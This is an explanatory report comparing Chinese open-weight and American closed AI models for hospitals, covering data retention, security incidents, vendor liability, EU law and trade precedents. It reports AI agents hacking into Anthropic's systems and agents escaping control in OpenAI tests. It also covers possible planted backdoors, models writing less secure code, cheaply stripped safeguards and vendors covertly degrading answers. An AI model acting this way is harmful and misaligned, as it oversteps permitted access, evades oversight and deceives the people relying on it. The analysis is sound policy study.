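The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's duty to save new logs on 26 September 2025, except for accounts linked to web domains that the publishers had identified. OpenAI also had to keep the logs it had already saved, except logs of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. So a hospital in Lyon fared better than one in Ohio, although the vendor and the court were both American. OpenAI says that only a small legal and security team can open the saved data.

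The publishers also wanted to read some of the conversations. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the court upheld orders for OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT logs with identifying details removed. The sample left out business accounts and software customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). It therefore excluded a hospital with a proper contract, but could include a doctor who had pasted the letter into a personal account. Removing the patient's name might not hide him if the text still described his job and his illness.

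In March the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026)). The publishers later asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting conversation logs (Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). A vendor that risks sanctions for deleting logs has a legal incentive to keep more data than its customers would like. Zero retention was the most reliable protection for software customers, because OpenAI had no stored text to preserve.

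### The intrusion at Anthropic

Vendors also have to keep intruders out. In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral revealed that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal business systems. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) summarises both companies' accounts, which come largely from a draft report that the Washington Post reviewed.

Cathedral was taking part in a programme that pays researchers for finding weaknesses. It says its agents found a way in through flaws in other companies' business software in less than 12 hours. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on Slack, the workplace chat service. Cathedral calls this a warning to every American company.

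Anthropic confirms that the researchers reached a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including business contacts and basic user account records. It says they did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, its source code or its model weights, and that they had first tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. It also accuses Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, adds that Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic cut off access the same day. Cathedral replies that it kept its access to data to an absolute minimum.

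Both companies have an interest in how people see this. Cathedral sells security tools, and one of its founders was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic needs customers to trust it with their text. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, read the draft at the Post's invitation. He thought the problem was significant and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better.

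On either account, the psychiatrist's letter would have been safe, but notes from a sales meeting about the hospital's plans might not have been. DeepSeek's lapse was worse, because it exposed users' conversations and finding them took no skill. Still, two incidents are too few to show that American vendors are generally more secure than Chinese ones, and undetected break-ins go unreported. Once a letter has leaked, the hospital may have a claim against the vendor, but that won't make the letter private again.

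### Closed weights inside the hospital

Some vendors will install a closed model in the customer's building. Google, for example, sells a version of Gemini that runs on machines without an internet connection. This protects data almost as well as self-hosting Chinese weights, since the vendor sees the letter only if the hospital sends logs or opens a connection for maintenance. The Pentagon's contract is some evidence that this separation can work, because the court found that Anthropic couldn't directly see what the military was doing with Claude. Such an installation suits ministries and banks better than a single hospital, which may not be able to afford one.

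### Hospitals outside the United States

The American closed service is also foreign to a hospital in Lyon or Osaka, and American law gives the US government two main ways to obtain the letter.

In criminal investigations, the CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers under American jurisdiction to produce data they possess or control, wherever they store it. Keeping data in Europe with an American company therefore doesn't put it beyond American investigators' reach. Congress passed the Act while the Supreme Court was considering Microsoft's refusal to hand over emails stored in Ireland, and the Act settled that question. Investigators generally still need a judge's warrant to get the contents of messages, so they can't browse a hospital's files at will. In June 2025, a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee French data would never go to American authorities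 without France's consent, though he said this had not yet happened.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, as renewed in 2024, lets American intelligence agencies compel American communications and computing companies to help collect the messages of foreigners outside the United States. An AI vendor probably counts as such a company. A special court approves the general procedures each year but not the individual targets. The renewal ran only until April 2026, so a hospital outside the United States should check which rules apply when it signs a contract. American agencies can also intercept traffic abroad without any company's help.

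A vendor may store text in one place and process it in another. OpenAI offers both storage and processing within the European Economic Area and Switzerland, but only storage in Japan. If the hospital in Osaka chose Japanese storage, OpenAI could still process its letter, and briefly store it, in another country. Account details and usage statistics can leave the region whether or not OpenAI also processes text there.

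If the hospital in Osaka downloads Kimi and runs it offline, neither Moonshot AI nor an American vendor receives the letter. Considering data alone, the Chinese weights are therefore the safer choice for that hospital. The hospital in Lyon could get the same protection by running Kimi or Mistral Large 4 offline. It could also use a French cloud company, but American courts might claim jurisdiction over that company if it did enough business in the United States.

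### What a chip can prove

A hospital that uses somebody else's machines can use confidential computing to rely less on the operator's promises. The processor keeps a protected area of memory encrypted so that the people who run the machine can't read it. The hospital uses remote attestation to check that the machine has this protection.

1. The hospital's software sends the server a random number and asks for a report.
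2. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the software in the protected area. It puts this in the report with the random number and an encryption key, and signs the report with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it.
3. The hospital's software checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the fingerprint with one that the hospital has approved. The random number shows that nobody is replaying an old report.
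4. If everything matches, the software encrypts the letter with the key from the report, so that only the program in the protected area can open it.

If this works, the cloud company holds only an encrypted copy, and that is all it could give to a court or lose to a thief. But the fingerprint identifies a program without showing what the program does, and the approved program could write every letter to a log. To rule that out, someone has to read its source code and confirm that the code produces that fingerprint. This is feasible when the hospital rents a machine and loads Kimi with open-source software it chose. A closed vendor would have to publish its serving software or let an independent auditor examine it. Apple does something like this for the servers behind its AI features, publishing the software images so that researchers can inspect them.

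The report can also cover the weights if the operator includes them in the measurement. The hospital would then know that the same file answered every request, which solves much of the problem of silent changes. It still wouldn't know whether the file had a backdoor or summarised letters accurately. If a closed model is installed at the hospital, the vendor can use the same technology to keep the weights encrypted so that the hospital can't examine them.

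The hospital must also trust the chip. TEE.fail, an attack that academic researchers described in October 2025, uses cheap equipment connected to a server's memory. On Intel machines, the researchers extracted the keys that sign these reports, so they could forge a report for a machine that protected nothing. On AMD machines, they extracted secret keys belonging to software running in the protected area. The attack requires physical access to the server, which the cloud company has. Confidential computing therefore protects the letter better against a nosy administrator or a remote intruder than against a cloud company that has decided to read it or has been ordered to by a government.

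## Who is legally answerable when a model causes harm

If a letter drafted by a model omits an allergy, or a vendor lets a letter leak, the hospital will want someone else to pay for the harm. Supporters of domestic closed models think liability is their strongest argument, because the vendor has signed a contract and has assets in the country. The hospital can check this by reading the public licences and standard contracts to see what each developer agrees to pay for.

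### Licences that come with the weights

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, according to the model card *GLM 5.2 FP8*. This common software licence lets anyone use, change and sell the model. In return, users accept it without a warranty and agree that its authors owe them nothing if it causes damage.

Moonshot AI (2025) used the same disclaimer for Kimi K2 and added one condition. Any commercial product or service with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the name "Kimi K2". Many American hospitals take in more than $20 million a month, so their lawyers would have to decide whether the condition applied, though it gives the hospitals nothing in return. The terms can also change between releases. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, contrasts K2's licence, which he calls "janky", with K3's, so the hospital should read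 the licence for the exact version it downloads.

The disclaimer doesn't bind a patient, who never accepted the licence, and many courts won't let anyone disclaim liability for deliberate harm. A hospital's claim against Z.ai over a planted backdoor might therefore survive the disclaimer, but the hospital would have to collect any damages from a company in China.

An American company that hosts the weights is easier to sue, but it has its own terms. On NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2* (2026) page, for example, NVIDIA's agreements govern the trial service and use of the model, and the MIT licence appears only as additional information.

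### What two American vendors promise

The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* with the services agreement OpenAI published in May 2025. OpenAI has since replaced that agreement with one dated January 2026. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes the new version's exclusion of indirect losses on its page *OpenAI Business Terms*. That page's machine-written summary gives the same twelve-month limit on what OpenAI will pay, and a separate ConductAtlas page quotes the same exceptions to that limit.

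| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Promise about quality | None | The service will match its documentation in all important respects |
| Most the vendor will pay | The customer's fees for the previous 12 months | The same |
| Vendor liabilities outside that cap | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence and wilful misconduct |
| Lost profits and other indirect losses | Excluded | Excluded, with some exceptions |
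| Where disputes go | An arbitrator in San Francisco, or in Dublin for European customers | An arbitrator, by video or in San Francisco |

An indemnity is a promise to defend someone against other people's claims and pay what those people win. Both vendors' indemnities cover only intellectual property claims. The vendor would normally pay if a newspaper sued the hospital because a letter copied an article, but it wouldn't pay if a patient sued because a letter omitted an allergy. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, add that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, and make customers responsible for what their agents do.

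The May 2025 agreement also requires the customer to indemnify OpenAI and defend it against claims related to "Customer Content", which includes the model's answers. The liability cap doesn't apply to indemnities. On a plain reading, a patient could sue OpenAI over the letter, free of any cap, and OpenAI could then require the hospital to cover the full amount. Anthropic's version covers claims about customers' inputs and forbidden uses, but not about answers in general. A hospital should look for this clause before it looks at the cap.

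The vendors accept more specific duties over data. In its *Data Processing Addendum*, Anthropic promises encryption, yearly security tests by outsiders, and notice within 48 hours of discovering a breach of personal data. Customers can audit its controls at their own expense, normally no more than once a year. OpenAI (2025) allows audits on similar terms, where data protection law requires them, to confirm that it handles personal data as agreed. Neither document gives customers the right to examine the weights or look for hidden behaviour. Some black-box audits might breach OpenAI's May 2025 terms, which forbid customers from bypassing safety measures or trying to discover the system's underlying components.

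Customers of closed models also have little redress when a provider changes or withdraws a service. Anthropic can end a contract without giving a reason on 30 days' notice, and it accepts no liability for losses when it suspends a service under its terms. If an OpenAI update makes a service materially worse, the customer can leave, but must decide within five business days of OpenAI's notice.

A government or a large hospital group may negotiate better terms than these standard ones. The standard terms don't provide a forum in Japan for the hospital in Osaka. It would have to bring a claim against either vendor under California law, and a claim against Anthropic would have to go before an arbitrator in San Francisco.

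### A flaw that costs $10 million

Suppose a coding model adds a flaw to an American company's scheduling software, and attackers use the flaw to break in. The company spends $1 million on repairs and loses $9 million through missed sales and refunds. This example assumes that the company accepted the published terms and would have paid a closed vendor $400,000 over the previous year. It also assumes that OpenAI's current agreement keeps the relevant terms of the 2025 one and that California law applies.

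| Model | Most it could recover for a careless error | Most it could recover for a proven, deliberate backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, self-hosted | Nothing | $10 million in principle, from a company in China |
| Claude | $400,000 | Probably $10 million |
| An OpenAI model | $400,000, or $10 million if OpenAI was grossly negligent | $10 million |

The repairs alone cost more than the cap, so it makes no difference here whether the refunds count as direct or indirect losses. The $400,000 is 4% of the total, and the company might not get even that. It would have to identify a promise the vendor broke, and Anthropic doesn't promise that code will be correct. OpenAI's promise about its documentation is a better basis for a claim, but the customer is responsible for checking the model's answers. California courts also generally reject negligence claims for purely financial losses between parties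 to a contract.

If Anthropic had deliberately planted a backdoor, its cap on damages would probably fail, even though its terms make no exception for wilful misconduct. California law doesn't allow a contract to excuse wilful injury, and in 2025 the state's Supreme Court ruled that a contract can't cap the damages either. If one employee had planted the backdoor secretly, the company would argue that the misconduct was the employee's and not its own.

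The company would need to prove three things:

1. The model wrote the flaw. The company's own saved replies and the software's edit history could show this.
2. The flaw caused the loss. This requires an ordinary investigation of the attack.
3. Somebody planted the flaw on purpose, or the vendor was grossly negligent. Without this, a closed vendor owes at most the capped amount.

The third is by far the hardest, and a closed vendor holds nearly all the evidence for it. The vendor has the weights, the training data and the records of which model answered. It may have deleted its copy of the request after 30 days, and by then it may also have changed the model. Arbitration usually gives a claimant less access to the other side's documents than a court would. Under the rules Anthropic has chosen, each side starts with the right to question one witness before the hearing.

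A company that hosted GLM-5.2 itself could rerun the request on its own copy and show a judge that one phrase produces the flaw every time. But the emails and training data that might reveal who intended it would be in China. Intent is also hard to prove from a model's behaviour. CrowdStrike found extra flaws in DeepSeek-R1's output, but thought they were probably a side effect of political training.

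### American states against OpenAI

An arbitration clause in a company's customer contract doesn't bind a state government. On 14 October 2026, attorneys general in eight states sued OpenAI in their own state courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) lists the states as Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The states allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, reinforces delusions and coaches people to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that they also blame the company for models that hacked into other businesses. OpenAI points to the protections it has built for children and says it will keep improving them.

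California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance. It wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, repayment of money improperly obtained, surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

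No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true. The suits show that states can sue a domestic developer and demand documents from it. A foreign government can try too, as British Columbia did when it sued OpenAI in September. But the reported claims concern harm to the public, not a business customer's losses from bad code that a model wrote.

California also claims in its complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replies that it published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and has cooperated with the attorney general. If the state's account is right, even a prosecutor with subpoena powers struggled to learn what had happened inside the company, and a single customer in arbitration,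 such as a hospital, would probably learn less.

### Suing a developer in China

An American company suing Z.ai would first have to persuade an American court that the court has jurisdiction over Z.ai. Posting free model weights for anyone to download might not be enough to establish that, but selling subscriptions to Americans would help. Because China objects to foreign plaintiffs sending court papers by post, the company would then have to deliver them through China's Ministry of Justice, which can take many months.

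Evidence is harder to get when it is stored in China, because the country's Data Security Law forbids organisations to give it to foreign courts without official permission. A company that suspected the Chinese state of ordering a backdoor would need that state's permission to obtain evidence held there.

An adopter that sued the Chinese developer Z.ai could win by default if Z.ai didn't appear, but it would then have to collect. The United States and China have no treaty on enforcing each other's court judgments. A court in Wuhan enforced a California judgment in 2017, and Chinese courts have since enforced a few others, but they can refuse on grounds such as public policy. Both countries belong to a convention on enforcing arbitration awards, so a customer that signs a contract with a Chinese developer should ask for an arbitration clause. Someone who only downloads the weights has no such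 contract.

American homeowners have shown that such a case can succeed. Starting in 2009, they sued Taishan Gypsum, a Chinese manufacturer, over plasterboard that gave off corrosive gas. Taishan at first ignored the suits. In 2014 a federal judge held it in contempt and barred it from doing business in the United States until it took part in the proceedings, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $248 million. The case took ten years and involved thousands of homes, and the judge's main leverage was Taishan's access to American customers. A court would have less leverage over a developer that gives its model away and earns its money in China.

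### The European rules

The hospital in Lyon has two European laws to consider. The AI Act regulates developers, and the Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation.

Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, have a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of their training data. A developer that releases its weights under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties. It also doesn't need to appoint a representative in the EU, as other foreign developers must. The European Commission's guidelines say that a licence doesn't count as free and open-source if it restricts use above a certain number of users, although it may require credit. Kimi K2's licence combines a user threshold with a credit requirement.

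These exemptions disappear if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common rule of thumb for training is

calculations ≈ 6 × parameters used per word fragment × fragments in the training data.

Training a model that uses 50 billion of its parameters at a time on 30 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. Using 70 billion parameters at a time would put the model above it. A mixture of experts as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro could therefore fall on either side. The developer of a model above the threshold must test it, including with simulated attacks, reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and tampering, and report serious incidents.

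A firm that trains someone else's model further becomes responsible as a developer only if it changes the model substantially. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computation used to train the original, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs. Even then, the firm's duties cover only its own changes. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but none of that money goes to a hospital harmed by a model.

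The new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, through the national laws that implement it. It counts software as a product, including cloud software, and a contract can't exclude or cap liability under it. Only individuals can claim, for injury, damage to private property or loss of private data. The patient in Lyon could therefore claim over a missing allergy, but the company that lost $10 million could not.

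The Directive also lets a court order the defendant to disclose the evidence it holds if the patient makes a plausible case. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the patient's explanation is likely. A closed vendor that controls updates can't avoid liability by arguing that the defect arose only after the original release.

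Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a patient injured by a product made outside the EU can claim against its importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU, as well as the manufacturer. If there is neither, a company that stores and ships the product may be liable. This works for physical goods, but it may leave the patient with nobody in the EU to claim against when a hospital downloads weights from a Chinese company. The Directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Z.ai charges nothing for GLM-5.2 but uses it to promote a business, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the exemption applies. Courts also haven't settled whether a file of weights alone is a product.

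Whoever builds on the model may be liable instead. A European firm that builds letter-writing software on GLM-5.2 is liable as its manufacturer, even if Z.ai is exempt. A firm that substantially modifies a finished product and sells it also counts as a manufacturer, and the AI Act's one-third threshold doesn't apply here. The Directive's definition includes organisations that develop products for their own use, so the Lyon hospital could be the manufacturer of a system it built from downloaded weights. If the hospital bought Claude or an OpenAI model instead, its contract would be with the vendor's Irish company, so the patient's lawyers would at least have a company inside the EU to pursue.

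### Penalties for something nobody finds

A developer that might plant a hidden behaviour, or fail to look for one, has to consider the chance of being caught as well as the penalty. In the usual economic model, the expected cost to the developer is

chance of discovery × chance that the victim can prove its case × amount paid.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that anyone discovers the $10 million flaw, and a 50% chance that the company can then prove its case. If the flaw is a careless error, the cap limits the vendor's liability to $400,000, so its expected cost is 0.2 × 0.5 × $400,000, or $40,000. If the flaw is a deliberate backdoor, the vendor is liable for the full $10 million and its expected cost is $1 million. A court would have to award $100 million for the vendor's expected cost to equal the whole loss. These probabilities are guesses, but nothing in the experiments with planted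 behaviour suggests that discovery is close to certain.

A domestic vendor also risks criminal charges against its staff and the loss of its customers, either of which could hurt it far more than a contract claim. This is a reason to think an American company's managers would be less likely to sabotage an American hospital than a developer under orders from a hostile state. Liability has less effect on a rogue employee who expects never to be identified, and almost none on an outsider who poisons the training data. Chinese developers want foreign customers too, and would lose many of them if someone found a backdoor in their published weights. That risk would deter a company acting for itself more than one that couldn't refuse an order.

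Liability probably works better against carelessness that visibly harms many people. Fortune reports that in August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every American state over harm to young people. A model that treats one employer's patients badly would be unlikely to lead to a similar case, because each patient would see only one bad letter.

The threat of a lawsuit can also discourage a company from looking for incidents in which it lost control of its models. California's complaint relies partly on OpenAI's admission to investigators that it lost control of agents during tests in more than 80 incidents, according to Xinhua. A company that never counted such incidents would have had no number to admit. But the state also accuses OpenAI of publicly disclosing only 27, so a company that finds incidents and doesn't disclose them takes a legal risk too.

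Accountability therefore justifies a somewhat lower estimate of the risk of hidden behaviour from a domestic vendor, but the reduction is much smaller than people often assume. A hospital with bargaining power could strengthen the deterrent. To make discovery and proof more likely, it could ask the vendor to keep each model version and the routing records for several years, and to let an independent expert examine them after a serious incident. It could also ask the vendor to accept uncapped liability for any behaviour that the vendor knew about and concealed.

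## How companies and governments have decided

The closest precedent for a government deciding whether to trust foreign AI models is Britain's treatment of Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. British experts examined Huawei's source code for almost ten years before the government excluded the company from new 5G networks.

### Britain's inspection of Huawei

Huawei opened an inspection centre, HCSEC, in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement with the British government. Huawei owned the centre and paid for it, but the staff held the same security clearance as British intelligence officers. From 2014, a board chaired by a senior government cyber-security official supervised them. In 2019 about 40 staff evaluated 42 products, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020).

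They kept finding basic mistakes, such as default passwords and memory errors in software that strangers could reach over the network. When Huawei repaired one set of critical flaws, it added a command that switched off some of the product's other defences. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) did not think the Chinese state was behind the defects, but any attacker who discovered them could use them.

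The inspectors also had to confirm that they were reading the right code by compiling Huawei's source themselves and checking that the result matched the software telephone companies had installed. Their first attempt, in 2011, failed because Huawei's staff had sent only part of the code. By the end of 2018 they had confirmed a match for one product, and a year later they had confirmed matches for eight builds. Huawei also supplied five versions of its 5G base station to Britain's four mobile operators, which increased the work.

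The HCSEC Oversight Board became less confident as the inspectors learned more. Its *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) still concluded that the risks to national security were sufficiently under control. From 2018 the board offered only "limited assurance", and by 2020 it had seen nothing to make it trust Huawei's promise to spend $2 billion on better engineering. The NCSC nevertheless regarded the discoveries as a sign that the arrangement worked. Even limited assurance was possible only because HCSEC had made the defects well understood.

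In January 2020 Britain decided to let Huawei keep a restricted role in 5G. That May, the United States tightened its export rules so that chip makers using American technology could no longer make chips that Huawei had designed. The NCSC expected Huawei to redesign its products in a hurry, using other companies' chips or untested tools, and thought it might be impossible to gain confidence in the results. The American rules also appeared to stop Huawei from sending designs and software to HCSEC, because HCSEC belonged to a company on the American sanctions list.

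The NCSC therefore advised operators not to use the redesigned 5G equipment. In July the government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of that year and ordered operators to remove existing Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Nobody had announced finding a backdoor. American officials and some British politicians had already been pressing for an exclusion, but the published technical reason was that US sanctions had made Huawei's future products too hard to check.

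### Kaspersky's code and Russian law

The Russian antivirus company Kaspersky also let governments and business customers review its source code, first at a centre it opened in Zurich in 2018 and later at others elsewhere. The US Commerce Department still banned its products in June 2024.

In its *Final Determination* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security accepted that Kaspersky's software might be good at catching viruses, but considered this irrelevant. Russian law requires Kaspersky to help the country's security service, and the company did not dispute this. Antivirus software needs access to everything on a computer, and Kaspersky could use an update to install malware or change what the program searched for. Reviewing the existing code could not rule out a harmful update later.

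Kaspersky denied that it could deliberately collect sensitive data about identifiable Americans. The department replied that the company's leaders could change its internal data policies at any time. It also rejected an offer to change Kaspersky's American operations and staffing, because employees in Russia would keep their technical access.

Another concern was that other companies sold Kaspersky's software inside their own products, so users might not know they had it. The full ban, which took effect on 29 September 2024, also covered this practice, according to Covington's *Commerce Department Issues First Final Determination and Prohibition Under the ICTS Rule* (2024).

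### How far the precedents apply to weights

The table applies the Commerce Department's concerns about Kaspersky to three ways of using a model.

| Concern | Chinese developer's own service | Chinese weights, self-hosted offline | American closed service, for the hospital in Osaka |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign government can give the developer orders | Yes | Yes, but orders given after the release can't affect the downloaded file | Yes |
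| The developer can change the product after the customer has tested it | Yes | No | Yes |
| The developer can reach the customer's data | Yes | No | Yes |
| Another company may sell it under a different name | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Most of the case against Kaspersky therefore applies to a hosted service, not to self-hosted weights. A ban on Chinese weights would have to be justified by what the developer might have done to them before release, or by the harm of depending on that developer for the next release.

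The Huawei precedent gives less reason to expect that inspection can establish trust. HCSEC had a cooperative vendor, readable source code and dozens of specialists, and could still offer only limited assurance. People examining a model's weights have no equivalent of that source code, and they can't require the developer to rewrite a bad part, as the NCSC required of Huawei.

But examiners of an open-weight model can use a checksum to prove that the file they test is the one the hospital runs, which avoids the problem HCSEC took eight years to begin solving. They also don't need the developer's permission, so a new sanction could not cut them off from a file they already have. A small country could set up one centre to examine the models its public services use, since it could not expect every hospital to employ 40 specialists.

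### What the House committees investigated

Two Republican committee chairmen in the House of Representatives think the United States is about to repeat the mistake it made with Huawei. In 2012 a House committee warned that Huawei's equipment threatened American networks, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

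On 20 November 2026, Andrew Garbarino, chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, and John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on China, published a 50-page report, "Beijing's AI Playbook". Over seven months they had obtained documents and briefings from three companies, some of the companies' internal evaluation records, and classified briefings from the government. They also consulted AI developers and met privately with federal agencies and researchers. The methods they list include no tests of their own. They investigated where the models came from, how developers trained them, and how companies acquire them, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026).

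| Company | What it used Chinese models for | What else the committees learned |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb (holiday rentals) | Customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls | The models run on servers in the United States, and Airbnb has paid no Chinese developer |
| DoorDash (food delivery) | 25 Chinese model families, each with running costs of at least $5,000 | Replacing one of them could take six months, and most of the others almost no time |
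| Anysphere (the Cursor coding platform) | Composer 2, a model sold under its own name, began as a Moonshot AI model | The public found out only when an independent developer identified the original |

These details come from IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). DoorDash's twenty-five families at $5,000 each come to a minimum of only $125,000, so the number of families is weak evidence of how much the company depends on them.

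The chairmen do not appear to accuse any of the three companies of breaking the law, and they accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending data to China. Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) reports that none of the companies immediately responded to requests for comment, so their side comes mainly from what they told the committees. In China, industry experts quoted in *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), by the state-run newspaper Global Times, called the inquiry politically driven and said it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

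Anysphere's case should worry buyers most, whatever they think of Chinese models. A hospital that strictly banned them could have bought Composer 2 without knowing it was breaking its own rule. It would have had no reason to compare the product with the Moonshot AI model it was based on.

### Public evidence and secret evidence

The chairmen's fifth finding is that Chinese models may behave differently "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The experiments with planted behaviour support this as a claim about language models in general, including American ones. As evidence about Chinese models in particular, the chairmen cite research in which some of these models wrote less secure code after politically sensitive prompts. CrowdStrike, which published the best-known study of this kind, suggested that the cause was a side effect of political training rather than sabotage.

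The public cannot check some of the other evidence. The report has a classified annex, and the chairmen do not name the American developer that told them about the hacking abilities of Z.ai's newest model. Secret evidence may be sound, and governments often have good reasons to protect its source, but a hospital can't tell whether the annex describes a backdoor, an ordinary software flaw or Chinese military purchases. The press accounts mention no claim that anyone had found a backdoor. The chairmen would have had good reason to publicise one if they could, so the lack of such a claim is slight evidence that they did not know of any.

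Several of the dangers they describe also don't depend on whether an organisation adopts the model. They write that someone could strip the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model for an estimated $4,400, cutting its refusals from about 95% of harmful requests to between 3% and 6%. They also point to an attacker who broke into South Korean banks, reportedly with a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Both examples concern what criminals can do with freely available weights, and an American hospital would face the same criminals whether or not it used the model to write discharge letters.

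The chairmen make 12 recommendations. They want the government to:

- fund an American effort to build open-weight models
- set a standard for tracing where a model came from, with an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product
- keep Chinese-developed models out of federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver, and out of high-risk functions in critical infrastructure
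- test Chinese models systematically

The bill of materials would have disclosed Composer 2's origin, which a buyer needs to know to investigate the supplier. It would not show whether the model was safe. American law treats health care as critical infrastructure, so the third proposal could apply to private hospitals if Congress or a regulator counted drafting a discharge letter as high-risk.

### A government warning about copying

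The chairmen also rely on a September 2026 advisory in which three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), accuse six developers of copying from American models. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai allegedly sent millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, often through intermediaries that hid who was asking, and trained their own models on the answers. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew. Readers could easily mistake these accusations of copying for evidence of backdoors.

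Some of the advisory's details are wrong or badly worded. The agencies write that DeepSeek copied from a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were not released until August and September 2025. This discrepancy is a reason not to treat every line of the advisory as established, though it does not refute the general accusation, which covers six companies and many models.

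Even if the whole accusation is true, it doesn't make a planted backdoor much more likely, because a company that copies another model's answers to save money wants its own model to be as useful as the original. The accusation does bear on whether the developers are honest. The US Treasury has also threatened to sanction companies that copy in this way. Sanctions could make it illegal for an American hospital to buy support or a licence from Moonshot AI, though they would not change a model file the hospital had already downloaded.

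The agencies advise American vendors to "subtly alter responses" to people they suspect of copying. A hospital that sends a closed model thousands of similar requests might look suspicious to an automatic system and get worse answers without knowing why. Anthropic had apologised for a hidden safeguard of this kind in Fable 5 three months before this advice. A hospital that uses a closed model should ask its vendor in writing to block suspicious requests openly and never to degrade answers secretly.

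### How many organisations use Chinese models

Nobody has a reliable count of how many people and organizations use Chinese models. The chairmen report that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading open-model repository over the preceding year, according to Bot Mutiny. But a student who tries a model once and a company that builds its business on it each count as one download, and automated systems may fetch the same file many times. Airbnb's assistant handles 80,000 exchanges a day, or about 29 million a year, possibly from a single downloaded copy. Download counts also leave out anyone who uses a Chinese model inside somebody else's product.

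Traffic is a better measure of use where it can be observed. China Economic Review's *US advisory says China’s open-source AI threatens US lead* reports that Chinese models also lead the usage rankings on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. The rankings leave out requests to models that companies run themselves, such as Airbnb's. They also leave out requests that large customers send directly to OpenAI or Anthropic, so they probably overstate the Chinese share among big companies.

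In late 2025, however, the investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated from a survey of American businesses that Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 1% of businesses' use of language models through developers' interfaces. Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic. Its figure is a year old and predates the strongest Chinese models and probably Composer 2. Spending figures would be no better as a measure of use, because neither Airbnb nor DoorDash paid the developers anything.

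The reasons buyers give are more consistent than the counts. In October 2025, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, which he called good, fast and cheap. His remark helped to prompt the investigation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). The committees acknowledged in their letter to DoorDash that companies choose these models for capability, lower cost and ease of customisation (House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026)). The best American open-weight model came tenth in the ranking they consulted, behind six Chinese ones.

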